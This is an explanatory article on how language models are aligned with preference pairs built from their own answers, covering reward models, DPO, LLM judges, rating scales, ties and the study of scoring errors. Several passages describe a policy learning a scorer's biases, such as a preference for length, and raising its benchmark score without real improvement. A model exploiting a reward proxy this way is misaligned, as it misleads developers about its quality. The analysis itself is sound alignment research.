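# Self-generated preference data and the reward model that scores it: does scoring quality limit the gains?

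## How a model's own answers become preference data

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting the next word in a very large body of text. That training alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers add a stage called alignment, in which they train the model towards answers that people find helpful, accurate and safe. This stage usually uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer. At first, human annotators decided which answer was better. Their work is slow and expensive, and it gets harder as models improve, because annotators struggle to judge answers on subjects the model handles better than they do.

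Automated alignment is meant to eliminate most of this work. *Self-Steering Optimization* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of automated alignment as scalable, high-quality alignment "with minimal human intervention". It takes the idea from a survey, *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which adds that human oversight remains necessary. The survey sorts the methods by what replaces the human label: an assumption about the model's own behaviour (for instance, that its most frequent answer is probably right), the example of another aligned model, feedback from another model, or feedback from an environment such as a software tool. The subject here is feedback from another model on answers that the model in training wrote itself.

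A language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. Researchers call the model in training, viewed as this probability distribution, the **policy**. A **reward model** is a second model that scores an answer, or compares two answers, in place of a human judge. Its score is the **proxy reward**. The **true reward** is the quality that the score is supposed to measure, and usually nobody can observe it directly.

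### One round, with one prompt

*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes what has become the standard procedure. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a previously trained reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the "chosen" answer, the lowest-scoring becomes the "rejected" answer, and the policy trains on the pair. Earlier work found that as few as five answers per prompt bring significant gains, and Xiao and colleagues also use five.

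In an invented example, the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" The policy samples K = 5 answers, and the reward model scores each one.

| Answer | Content | Proxy reward | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starch recrystallises faster just above freezing, so the crumb hardens sooner. Short and correct. | 2.1 | none |
| B | The dry air in the fridge draws the water out of the loaf. Plausible, but not the main cause. | 0.4 | none |
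| C | The starch explanation at greater length, with storage tips. One tip is false: that a freezer makes bread stale even faster. | 3.0 | chosen |
| D | Bread does not go stale in a fridge. | −1.2 | rejected |
| E | The starch explanation, buried in a history of baking. | 1.7 | none |

C and D form the training pair. A, B and E drop out, and their scores with them.

A baker would have put A first. The proxy reward and the true reward therefore rank different answers first, but the same answer last. Xiang and colleagues define the accuracy of preference data as the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. The pair of C and D is accurate by that measure, because C, even with its false tip, is better than D. But training on the pair makes all of C more probable, including the tip.

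Their other criterion for good preference data is that it should be on-policy, meaning that the answers lie where the policy already puts a high probability. Training lowers the probability of the rejected answer, and this achieves little if the policy would hardly ever have written it. Answers that the policy has just drawn from its own distribution meet this condition almost by construction. (Xiang and colleagues' own method takes another route. It prompts the policy with one good and one bad principle for each query, so the order of the pair comes from the instructions and no reward model scores the answers.)

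The developer repeats these steps for thousands of prompts. Xiao and colleagues take theirs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of more than 61,000 prompts. A round ends when the policy has trained on the resulting pairs. The developer can stop there or use the new policy to generate answers for the next round. Training in such rounds on comparisons among the policy's own answers is called self-play.

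### What a score means

The scores 3.0 and −1.2 have no unit. They get a meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two answers, r is the reward, and σ is the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. The reward difference is 4.2 for C against D, which gives a probability of 98.5%, and 0.9 for C against A, which gives 71%.

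Developers also use this formula to train the reward model, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains. In its account, human preferences come from an underlying reward function to which nobody has access. Developers collect pairs of answers that people have labelled, then adjust the reward model until the Bradley-Terry formula gives those labels the highest possible probability. The result is an estimate of the underlying function, and its quality depends on the labelled pairs and on how closely new answers resemble them.

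The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so if the reward model added 10 to all five scores in the table, every probability would stay the same. A 3.0 on the bread prompt and a 3.0 on a prompt about tax law therefore do not necessarily mean equal quality.

### From the pair to a changed policy

The older way of using a reward model is reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes answers, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. Its objective has two parts:

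maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average proxy reward of the answers that the policy π gives. π₀ is the reference policy, normally the policy before training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀ and is zero if nothing has changed. One can estimate it by sampling answers from π and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π₀. β sets how heavily this divergence counts against the proxy reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀.

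According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of answer that the reward model scores accurately, and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Training with this objective updates only the policy π, while the reward model and the reference policy stay fixed (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

The objective has an exact solution, which matters for the question of a ceiling:

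π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each answer is the starting policy's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the score, divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, so the odds of y against y′ are the old odds times exp((r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/β). The 0.9-point gap between C and A multiplies the odds of C against A by about 2.5 when β = 1 and by about 8,100 when β = 0.1.

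Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets round this. They solve the equation above for r, put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, and Z(x) drops out. The remaining loss contains only probabilities that the two language models can supply:

L = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

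y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Each logarithm measures how much more (or less) probable that answer has become since training began. Training minimises the average of L over all pairs. There is no separate term for the KL penalty; Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that it enters through the reference model.

At the start, π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms for the bread pair are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training then makes C twice as probable and D an eighth as probable, the loss falls to 0.564 with β = 0.1, the value that Xiang and colleagues use. Each step pushes the probability of C up and that of D down, and the push is strongest on pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order.

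This loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, which affects what the scores can achieve. The loss can fall because D becomes less probable, even if C hardly becomes more probable. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier observations of this.

The other property is that the answer with the higher score is always labelled as preferred. The derivation assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, in which case a labeller would prefer D to C about 15 times in a thousand. Once the pair is formed, the 4.2-point gap between C and D is not used in the loss, so a pair with a gap of 0.1 would count just as much.

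A reward model can also improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-n, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest proxy reward. For the five bread answers, that is C again. Developers also use the method to select answers for further training, and it is a convenient test of a reward model because the policy does not change. Wu and colleagues tried it with n = 16 on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model's length-controlled win rate (explained below) rose from 17.1% to 22.5%.

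### Three kinds of scorer

The table above assumes a **scalar reward model**, which takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number with no upper or lower limit. Developers typically build one by adding a layer that outputs a single value to a language model. Xiao and colleagues use one such model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Two different answers rarely get exactly the same score because the number can take any value.

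A **pairwise model** reads two answers together and compares them. The best-known example in this literature is PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters introduced in *LLM-Blender* (2023). It outputs a relative reward s(y, y′), which is positive if y is the better answer. To find the best and worst of five answers, Wu and colleagues compare each answer with all five and average the results, so each answer still gets its own score.

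PairRM's relative rewards can be inconsistent, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, a loop that single scores can never form. Whether this is a fault is debatable. Wu and colleagues count it as an advantage because psychologists have found similar loops in human choices. However, averaging over the five answers removes the loop from the ranking used to choose the pair.

An **LLM judge** is a general language model prompted to assess an answer and give a verdict, often a whole number on a short scale such as 1 to 5. It needs no training of its own, and a developer can change the criteria by editing the prompt. However, short scales produce many ties, and the order of the answers can sway a comparison. Cao and colleagues list this position bias among the obstacles to good preference data. The judge may be the policy itself, as in self-rewarding models.

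### How researchers measure the gain

A higher proxy reward after training is weak evidence that a model's answers have improved, because training optimizes that reward directly. Researchers therefore use benchmarks with a different judge. AlpacaEval 2.0, which Xiao and colleagues call the most widely used in this field, consists of 805 instructions. The tested model and a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the reference model scores 50% against itself.

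This judge favors longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the reference model for concise answers and then for detailed ones, and its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a regression to the judge's verdicts with three terms: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the reference answer, and how hard the instruction was. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, asking for concise or detailed answers moves the win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raises the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

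Arena-Hard works similarly but uses 500 harder queries, selected from prompts that real users wrote. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement with the Chatbot Arena ranking and a cost of about $20 per evaluation.

Close agreement with Chatbot Arena shows that these judges rank very different models much as people do. It is weaker evidence that they can detect small differences between two versions of one model, which most experiments on self-generated data compare. The judge is also a language model, and its score is another proxy reward. If it shares a bias with the reward model used in training, the policy can learn that bias, which will raise its benchmark score. The length correction removes the best-known of these biases.

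### What comes from outside

The loop has three inputs: the prompts, the starting policy and the scorer. These determine the answers, the pairs and the changes to the policy, apart from the effects of random sampling and the training settings.

The gains also depend on the prompts and the starting policy. Xiao and colleagues measure a prompt's difficulty by the mean score of its answers (1.2 for the bread prompt, though they average over ten answers), which assumes that scores are comparable across prompts. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with this measure in more than 85% of cases. Training an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on the hardest quarter of the prompts raised its length-controlled win rate from 18.1% to 24.2%, while training it on the same number of easier prompts raised it to 29.5%. With a stronger starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two sets of prompts gave nearly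 the same win rate (34.3% against 34.8%).

The scorer is the only source of information about the quality of the new answers, since neither the prompts nor the starting policy provides any. This is why Cao and colleagues write that the reward model's performance determines the "potential upper bound" of alignment. They make this claim in passing, citing earlier work but not testing it themselves. It raises the question behind all the experiments with fixed reward models, which is what a policy can learn that an unchanging scorer cannot detect.

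Suppose a sixth answer, F, is identical to C except that it corrects the false tip about the freezer, and the reward model also gives it 3.0. Because the scores are equal, the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective, taken literally, keeps the same odds of F against C as the starting policy. The scores create no incentive to replace the false tip with the true one, however long training lasts.

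Real training does not follow the formula exactly, because all answers share the same weights. Pairs from other prompts, on which the reward model did separate true from false, may therefore make F more probable here too. A scorer also does not have to be able to write the answers it ranks. Wu and colleagues improved models of 7 and 8 billion parameters using PairRM, which does not generate text, as their only outside supervision.

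## What a score from 1 to 5 keeps and loses

Equal scores like those of C and F are unusual with a scalar reward model but common with an LLM judge that gives whole numbers on a short scale. Developers still use such judges, partly because they can define what each number means.

### From ratings to training data

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, train a model to think through the risks of a request before it answers. The policy is its own judge. A prompt asks it to rate the helpfulness of an answer from 1 to 5 and to label the answer safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues rescale both ratings to the range from −1 to 1 and combine them into one reward:

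R = S · H + 2S

H is the helpfulness rating, and S is the safety rating, which is 1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. A safe answer gets a reward between 1 and 3 and an unsafe one between −3 and −1, so no unsafe answer can outrank a safe one. Five helpfulness ratings and two safety labels allow ten different rewards.

The method uses these rewards to value individual reasoning steps, then builds pairs from those values. The policy writes its reasoning in steps, and a tree search tries several continuations of a step and completes them into full answers. A step's value comes from the rewards of the answers that followed from it. Two continuations of the same step form a pair if the gap between their values exceeds one threshold and the better value exceeds another. The first threshold ensures a clear difference, and the second ensures that the chosen step is good in itself. Zhang and colleagues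 adjust both thresholds until they have a certain amount of data, so neither marks a fixed standard of quality. Because a value draws on several answers, it can fall between the ten possible rewards, so the thresholds work on a finer scale than the ratings.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese family of language models, describes a simpler recipe. The open model gpt-oss-120b rates several answers to each prompt for helpfulness, in whole numbers from 1 to 10. The highest- and lowest-rated answers form a preference pair if the highest rating is above 6 and the gap is at least 2. For safety prompts, the scale runs from 1 to 5, the highest rating must be above 3, and the gap must be at least 1.

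When scores are whole numbers, requiring a gap of at least 1 excludes only ties. The helpfulness rule excludes more. A prompt yields no pair if its answers all scored 6 or less, or if they all scored 9 or 10, so the policy never trains on a comparison between a 9 and a 10.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, use ratings without forming pairs. One model writes the prompts and answers them. The starting version of that model then scores each exchange from 0 to 7, adding one point for each criterion met, as in the additive 5-point prompt of self-rewarding models. The prompt earns one point for containing a recognisable task and another for being clear and specific. The answer earns one point each for being understandable to the user, covering a significant part of the question, covering the core of the question comprehensively, being concise and well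 organised, and having a style the user will like.

Two answers to the same prompt should get the same points for the prompt, which leaves only six possible totals to tell them apart. Those totals also combine different faults, so a rambling answer that covers everything can get the same total as a crisp answer that leaves out something essential.

Kuba and colleagues add the points to the score from a scalar reward model, then subtract the average for all answers to that prompt. Answers above the average become more probable, and answers below it become less probable. If every answer gets 6 points, the points cancel and only the scalar scores determine which answers become more probable. The sum also mixes two unrelated units, so the influence of the points depends on how much the scalar scores vary.

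### Levels and differences

A minimum score for the chosen answer makes sense only if a score means the same thing for every prompt. A 1-to-5 scale with written criteria is meant to work this way, so a 2 stands for a poor answer even if the other four answers are worse. A scalar reward model's scores have no such fixed meaning, because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. With such a model, a rule that the chosen answer must score above 3 would let through answers of different quality on different prompts.

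A 1-to-5 scale can also remove pairs of nearly equal responses. Two responses with scalar scores of 2.1 and 2.0 form a pair that counts as much in DPO as any other. If both get a 4 on the short scale, they form no pair unless the developer breaks the tie. Losing the pair keeps an arbitrary label out of the training data if the 0.1 difference was noise, but it discards useful information if the difference reflected real quality.

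### How often answers tie

In an invented example, an LLM judge gives a policy's answers the scores 1 to 5 with these probabilities:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Two independent answers tie if both get a 1, or both get a 2, and so on up to 5:

P(tie) = 0.02² + 0.05² + 0.13² + 0.50² + 0.30² = 0.36

If the judge used all five scores equally often, the probability would be 0.20. With n equally common scores it is 1/n, so by this measure the scale in the example is equivalent to one with 2.8 equally common scores.

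Ties affect more than 36% of prompts, because the developer wants the best of several answers. With five answers per prompt, two or more share the top score on 64% of prompts, and the chosen answer is then picked from them at random. Two or more share the bottom score on only 43% of prompts, because answers are spread more thinly across the low scores. Requiring a gap of at least 2 between the scores in a pair would leave 40% of prompts without a pair. These figures assume that scores are independent, but answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, which should make ties even more common.

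Real judges can crowd their scores even more. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 tasks from six benchmarks and then rated its own answers from 0 to 5. It gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. If each of five answers to a prompt had that chance independently, all five would get the maximum on 31% of prompts, and those prompts would yield no preference pair. Some of this crowding is justified, since the benchmarks include mathematics problems on which a correct solution deserves full marks. But the scores also averaged 97.4 out of 100 on Arena-Hard, where most queries have no single right answer.

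*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) had three judges score 15,406 candidate answers from UltraFeedback in five scoring formats. With the binary (yes-or-no) format, several answers tied for the top score on 77 to 78% of prompts, so most selections were random picks among tied answers.

A tie can help or hurt, depending on whether the judge would have ranked the tied answers correctly. Suppose a judge rates the five bread answers from 1 to 5 and gives A, C and E a 4, B a 3 and D a 1. D is still the rejected answer, but the chosen answer is now A, C or E, each with a probability of one third. The scalar reward model always chose C, the answer with the false tip, whereas the coarse scale leads to A, the best answer, one time in three. If the reward model had ranked its top answers correctly, it would always have chosen A, and the same tie could only make the choice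 worse.

Developers commonly discard tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) cites the developers of Llama 3, who dropped pairs of similar answers before DPO, and calls the practice wasteful. It proposes variants of DPO that can learn from ties. In translation and summarisation, adding ties to the data worsened the results of ordinary DPO but not those of the variants. Models trained with the variants also stayed closer to the reference policy. However, these variants treat a tie as evidence that two answers are equally good. Many ties on a 1-to-5 scale occur only because the scale has no number between 4 and 5, and training on those would teach the policy that real differences do not matter.

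### Favourite numbers

Judges use long scales unevenly, so a longer scale may reduce ties less than expected. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to rate summaries from 1 to 100. Most of the 64,000 ratings they counted were between 70 and 100, and the models almost never gave a score from 1 to 60. Scores of 90 and 95 were far more common than scores such as 92, a preference for round numbers that people share.

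Kim and colleagues found that judges keep favouring certain numbers even when those numbers don't line up with the scale's limits. Asked for a score between 6.2 and 7.2, GPT-5-mini answered 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, that score is 80, whereas the same judge's favourite score on the 0-to-5 scale is 5, which converts to 100.

They then added an instruction to give a fully correct answer the maximum score. Before this change, 64.8% of the scores on one set of mathematics problems differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale; afterwards, 3.2% did. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, presumably because "fully correct" is harder to apply to open-ended answers. No developer would choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 for training data, but the experiment isolates the effect of the scale because the answers and the criteria stayed the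 same.

Gondara and colleagues estimate that a scale from 0 to 100 is used so unevenly that it is worth 7 to 12 equally used levels. That is two to three times as many as a scale from 1 to 5 provides, even though the longer scale has about twenty times as many numbers. They also found that these properties depend almost entirely on the format and hardly on the judge. If a scale had 7 to 12 equally common levels, two independent answers would tie 8 to 14% of the time.

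### Ratings against direct comparisons

A judge can rate answer A above answer C and then prefer C when it sees the two side by side. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measure how often this happens. They collect pairs of answers to 580 questions from two benchmarks, 10,800 pairs in all, and let the same judge rate each answer from 1 to 5 and also compare the two directly. A pair counts as a conflict in any of these cases:

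- one answer has the higher rating, but the comparison favours the other answer or ends in a tie;
- both answers have the same rating, but the comparison has a winner.

With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, 23.32% of pairs were conflicts. This figure includes both reversals and cases where the rating was too coarse to show a preference. Wang and colleagues also balanced the data so that every rating level occurs equally often. A competent policy's answers cluster at 4 and 5, so equal ratings with a clear winner in the comparison should be more common among them.

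Two developers with the same judge and the same answers would therefore train on partly different labels if one used ratings and the other used comparisons. The comparisons are not necessarily right, however. Wang and colleagues found that 15.22% of small groups of answers had inconsistent comparisons. A few were loops of the kind PairRM can produce, but most involved ties, where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A was better than C. This may not be a mistake, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Gondara and colleagues found position bias, which is harder to excuse, in both of their comparative formats, though judges differed in which position they favoured.

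### The expected score

Before an LLM judge writes a rating, it computes a probability for each number it could write. Ordinary scoring keeps a single number and discards the probabilities. The expected score uses all of them:

E[s] = Σ s · p(s)

In another invented example, the judge gives both A and C a 4, with these probabilities behind the two ratings:

| Answer | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
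|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.1 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.4 |

The tie is gone, and C, which contains the false tip, is again the chosen answer. An expected score restores the judge's finer preferences, along with any errors in them.

Wang and colleagues ask the judge for a rating out of 100, use the probabilities of each rating to calculate the expected score, and convert the result back to the original range. For direct comparisons, they show the judge each pair in both orders and add up the probabilities of each outcome. Together these changes lowered the share of conflicts from 23.32% to 14.89% and the share of inconsistent groups from 15.22% to 4.40%.

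Part of the first improvement is automatic because nearly continuous scores seldom tie, so cases with equal ratings and a clear winner almost disappear. Breaking those ties at random would turn half of them into agreements. The important question for training data is whether the expected score breaks ties better than chance.

Scoring quality does seem to limit the gains. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that when the judge's most likely scores for two answers tie, the mean of the distribution still picks the better answer with useful accuracy. These ties explain why single scores do worse than means overall. Moving from 9 to 99 possible scores greatly reduced ties for other ways of choosing a single score, such as rounding, but not for the most likely score. This would happen if the judge's most likely score were usually one of a few numbers,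 such as 90 or 95, because it would then tie about as often on a long scale as on a short one.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tests the remedy in a pipeline for generating preference data, comparing the expected score with the single most probable one. The judge is the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the expected score raised the average result from 0.698 to 0.744. The largest gain mentioned, from 0.729 to 0.833, was on a subtask that tests how a judge handles similar answers. On human-labelled AlpacaEval data, agreement with people rose from 60.4% to 62.7%, but the rank correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.67.

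The method needs access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial providers do not offer. As a substitute, Stureborg and colleagues drew ten ratings of the same summary and averaged them. This raised the correlation with human experts from 0.339 to 0.397 on a 1-to-5 scale but lowered it from 0.428 to 0.389 on a 1-to-10 scale. They had to sample with more randomness to get ten different ratings, and they suspect that this caused the drop. Averaging also does little to separate two answers when the judge is nearly certain of both scores. If the judge puts 99% of the probability on 4 for each answer, their expected scores will be almost the same.

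### Three comparisons of scales

The studies that compare rating scales differ on which is best. In the oldest, by Stureborg and colleagues, GPT-4 rated the summaries in SummEval on several scales, and the 1-to-10 scale matched expert ratings best on average. SummEval contains 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles, all rated by experts for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The study measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when GPT-4 and the experts rank the summaries in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

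Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, including SummEval. They averaged the students' ratings and the models' ratings and compared the two averages with the intraclass correlation coefficient. This coefficient is high only if the ratings themselves match, so it falls if one group gives consistently higher ratings, even when both groups put the items in the same order.

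| Measure of agreement with people | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stureborg and colleagues: Kendall's τ, SummEval | 0.339 | 0.428 | 0.383 |
| Li and colleagues: intraclass correlation, all items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Li and colleagues: intraclass correlation, SummEval only | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |

The scale up to 10 is the best in the first row and the worst in the others. This reversal also appears on SummEval, so the choice of texts cannot fully explain it, although Li and colleagues used only 25 SummEval items.

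A likelier reason is that they allowed fractions on every scale. A rater who can give 3.7 out of 5 has as many levels as one who can give 74 out of 100. Their experiment varied the range of the numbers but did not limit the number of levels, so it doesn't support using whole numbers from 1 to 5. In the study by Stureborg and colleagues, the shortest scale had exactly five levels, which led to ties.

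The two coefficients also measure different things. Training pairs depend on how the answers to one prompt are ranked, so Kendall's τ is the closer match. Agreement on the scores themselves matters when the chosen answer must meet a threshold.

Neither ranking of the scales is very firm. For a correlation of about 0.85 measured on 150 items, the standard error is roughly 0.02, which is larger than the difference between the scales up to 5 and up to 100. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the 0-to-10 scale did best. The choice of judge mattered more than the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement with people ranged from 0.596 for a small Mistral model to 0.816 for GPT-4o, while switching scales changed any one judge's agreement by at most 0.072.

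Stureborg and colleagues also tried two scales with 13 levels each. The correlation was 0.413 with decimals such as 4.33 and 0.369 with the words "weak" and "strong" in front of a whole number. Changing only the wording made about half as much difference as going from five levels to ten.

Kim and colleagues tested the widest range of formats, with thirteen scales from 0 to 1 up to 0 to 1,000, including deliberately odd ones such as −3.7 to 8.9. They had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers in every format, then converted the scores to a 0-to-100 range. After conversion, 14.2% of scores differed from those on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Scores shifted more often on tasks that call for judgement than on tasks with a checkable answer. The average Arena-Hard score was 97.4 on the 0-to-5 scale and 93.3 on both the 0-to-10 and 0-to-100 scales, so the same relative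 threshold would select different answers.

Kim and colleagues had answers from eight models rated in six formats on two benchmarks, and the models' ranking was the same every time. This is reassuring for anyone who compares models, but it is weak evidence about preference pairs, because an average over 500 tasks can preserve the order of two models even if many individual scores tie. A developer who builds pairs has to order five answers by one policy to the same prompt, and these answers usually differ much less than the eight models' averages do.

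Correlations can hide the damage that tied scores do. Gondara and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ both with an adjustment for ties (τ_b) and without one (τ_a). The yes-or-no format was the best of all the formats by τ_b but the worst by τ_a, and it was also the worst at finding the top answer. Someone who has to pick one answer must break ties at random, so τ_b is the wrong guide for building training data.

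The evidence suggests that a finer scale adds information up to about ten levels, and that further levels go largely unused or add noise, although this limit varies with the criterion. For GPT-4 on SummEval, the 1-to-100 scale was slightly better than 1-to-10 for coherence (0.463 against 0.450) and much worse for relevance (0.339 against 0.462). The tests on tied pairs suggest that the judge's probabilities hold more information, which a developer can use without lengthening the scale.

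### From better scores to better models

All these results concern how well scores match human judgement or the judge's own comparisons. They do not show that a better match leads to a better policy.

Ratings on short scales can contribute to successful training. After the full procedure of Zhang and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 was 13.11 percentage points higher than before. Kuba and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they ran their method with and without the seven points. Their starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning and won 40.9% of comparisons with the original model. (The original model wins only a third of comparisons with itself, because ties count separately.) After self-play with the scalar reward model alone, the win rate was 40.0%. With the points added, it was 43.1%. The score with eight possible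 values therefore added information that the unbounded score lacked, perhaps because its written criteria covered qualities that the scalar model's score did not reflect. Neither experiment varied the length of the scale.

Gondara and colleagues changed only the scoring format and kept the candidate answers, the judge's prompt, the sampling settings and the number of selected examples the same. They trained 66 models on the selected data and had LLM judges make four separate evaluations of each model. Data selected by a judge beat randomly selected data under every evaluation judge, even after corrections for length and formatting. But they could not detect any ranking among the scoring formats. Models trained on data selected by yes-or-no verdicts were not measurably worse than those trained on data selected with a scale from 0 to 100, even though the yes-or-no verdicts left most selections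 to chance.

This may mean that the differences were too small to detect, or that ties at the top are harmless when all the tied answers are good. In the second case, most of the benefit would come from excluding bad answers. The experiment used instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected answers and sees no rejected ones. There seems to be no equivalent experiment with preference pairs and DPO.

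A similar result would not be surprising at first when each pair consists of the best and the worst answer, because even a coarse scale separates a 5 from a 2, and ties mostly affect which of several good answers becomes the chosen one. The scale should matter more once the policy rarely writes a bad answer. If all five answers deserve a 4 or a 5, whole-number scores provide either no pair or a pair that differs by one point, and further improvement depends on how well the judge can rank the best answers.

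## How scoring errors pass into the training pairs

A wrong score affects DPO only if it changes which answer is chosen or rejected. In the bread example, the reward model could give A, B and E any scores between −1.2 and 3.0, and C and D would still form the pair. Scoring C at 30 would also make no difference, because the loss doesn't depend on the size of the gap between scores.

The error that mattered was ranking C above A. It gave the policy a worse chosen answer to learn from, but the pair was still labeled correctly. An error large enough to rank D first would have been worse, because training would then have made a false answer more probable.

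Reinforcement learning offers less protection against scoring errors because it uses the score of every answer. Errors in the scores of A, B and E would also affect the policy.

### Random errors

In the simplest case, a score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. Suppose that both follow a normal distribution with the same variance, and that the error has nothing to do with the answer's quality or with the errors in other scores. The correlation between score and quality is then ρ = 1/√2 = 0.707. For two answers drawn at random, the scorer gets the order right with probability

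P(right order) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π = 0.75

A developer who labelled random pairs with this scorer would get a quarter of them wrong. Taking the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers works much better, because their scores lie 2.33 standard deviations apart on average and random error alone seldom produces such a wide gap. If g is the gap in standard deviations of the score, the label is right with probability

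P(right label) = Φ( ρg / √(2(1 − ρ²)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Gap between the two scores (standard deviations) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.33 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the label is right | 64% | 76% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

The gap varies from prompt to prompt, and narrow gaps lower label accuracy more than wide gaps raise it. Across all prompts, about 92% of the labels are correct.

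Scoring errors weaken the training pairs even when the label is right. The chosen answer is on average 0.82 standard deviations better than the policy's typical answer, whereas a perfect scorer would choose one that is 1.16 better. The quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrinks in the same proportion, from 2.33 standard deviations to 1.64.

### Errors that repeat from pair to pair

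Suppose instead that the random error in the scores is replaced by a bonus for length, and that this bonus varies as much as quality does and is unrelated to it. The scorer's accuracy stays at 75% for random pairs and 95% for pairs whose quality differs by the average gap between the best and worst of five answers. But the pairs are worse training data, because the chosen answers now exceed the rejected ones by 1.64 standard deviations in length as well as in quality.

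Random scoring errors have no common feature that a policy could learn, so they largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. A bias toward longer responses doesn't cancel out, because length is easy to learn and the errors always favor it. Training then pushes the policy toward longer responses as strongly as toward better ones, even though most of the labels are right.

Sampling more answers or keeping only the pairs with the widest score gaps does not remove this bias, because the differences in quality and length both grow with the score gap and their ratio stays the same.

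Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored responses strengthens whatever relation the scores have to quality, so it makes the labels worse on some prompts, where that relation is negative. If longer answers to a certain type of question tend to be poorer, the scorer's length bonus can outweigh quality, so that scores and quality have a correlation of, say, −0.2. The scorer then ranks 44% of random pairs correctly, but only 37% of pairs whose score gap equals the average gap between the highest and lowest of five responses.

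A fixed reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring the answer again does not correct an error. But the policy keeps generating new answers, so an error that depends on one odd phrase will rarely recur and behaves much like random noise. A bias toward long answers (which PairRM has), a confident tone or a common misconception, however, affects pair after pair.

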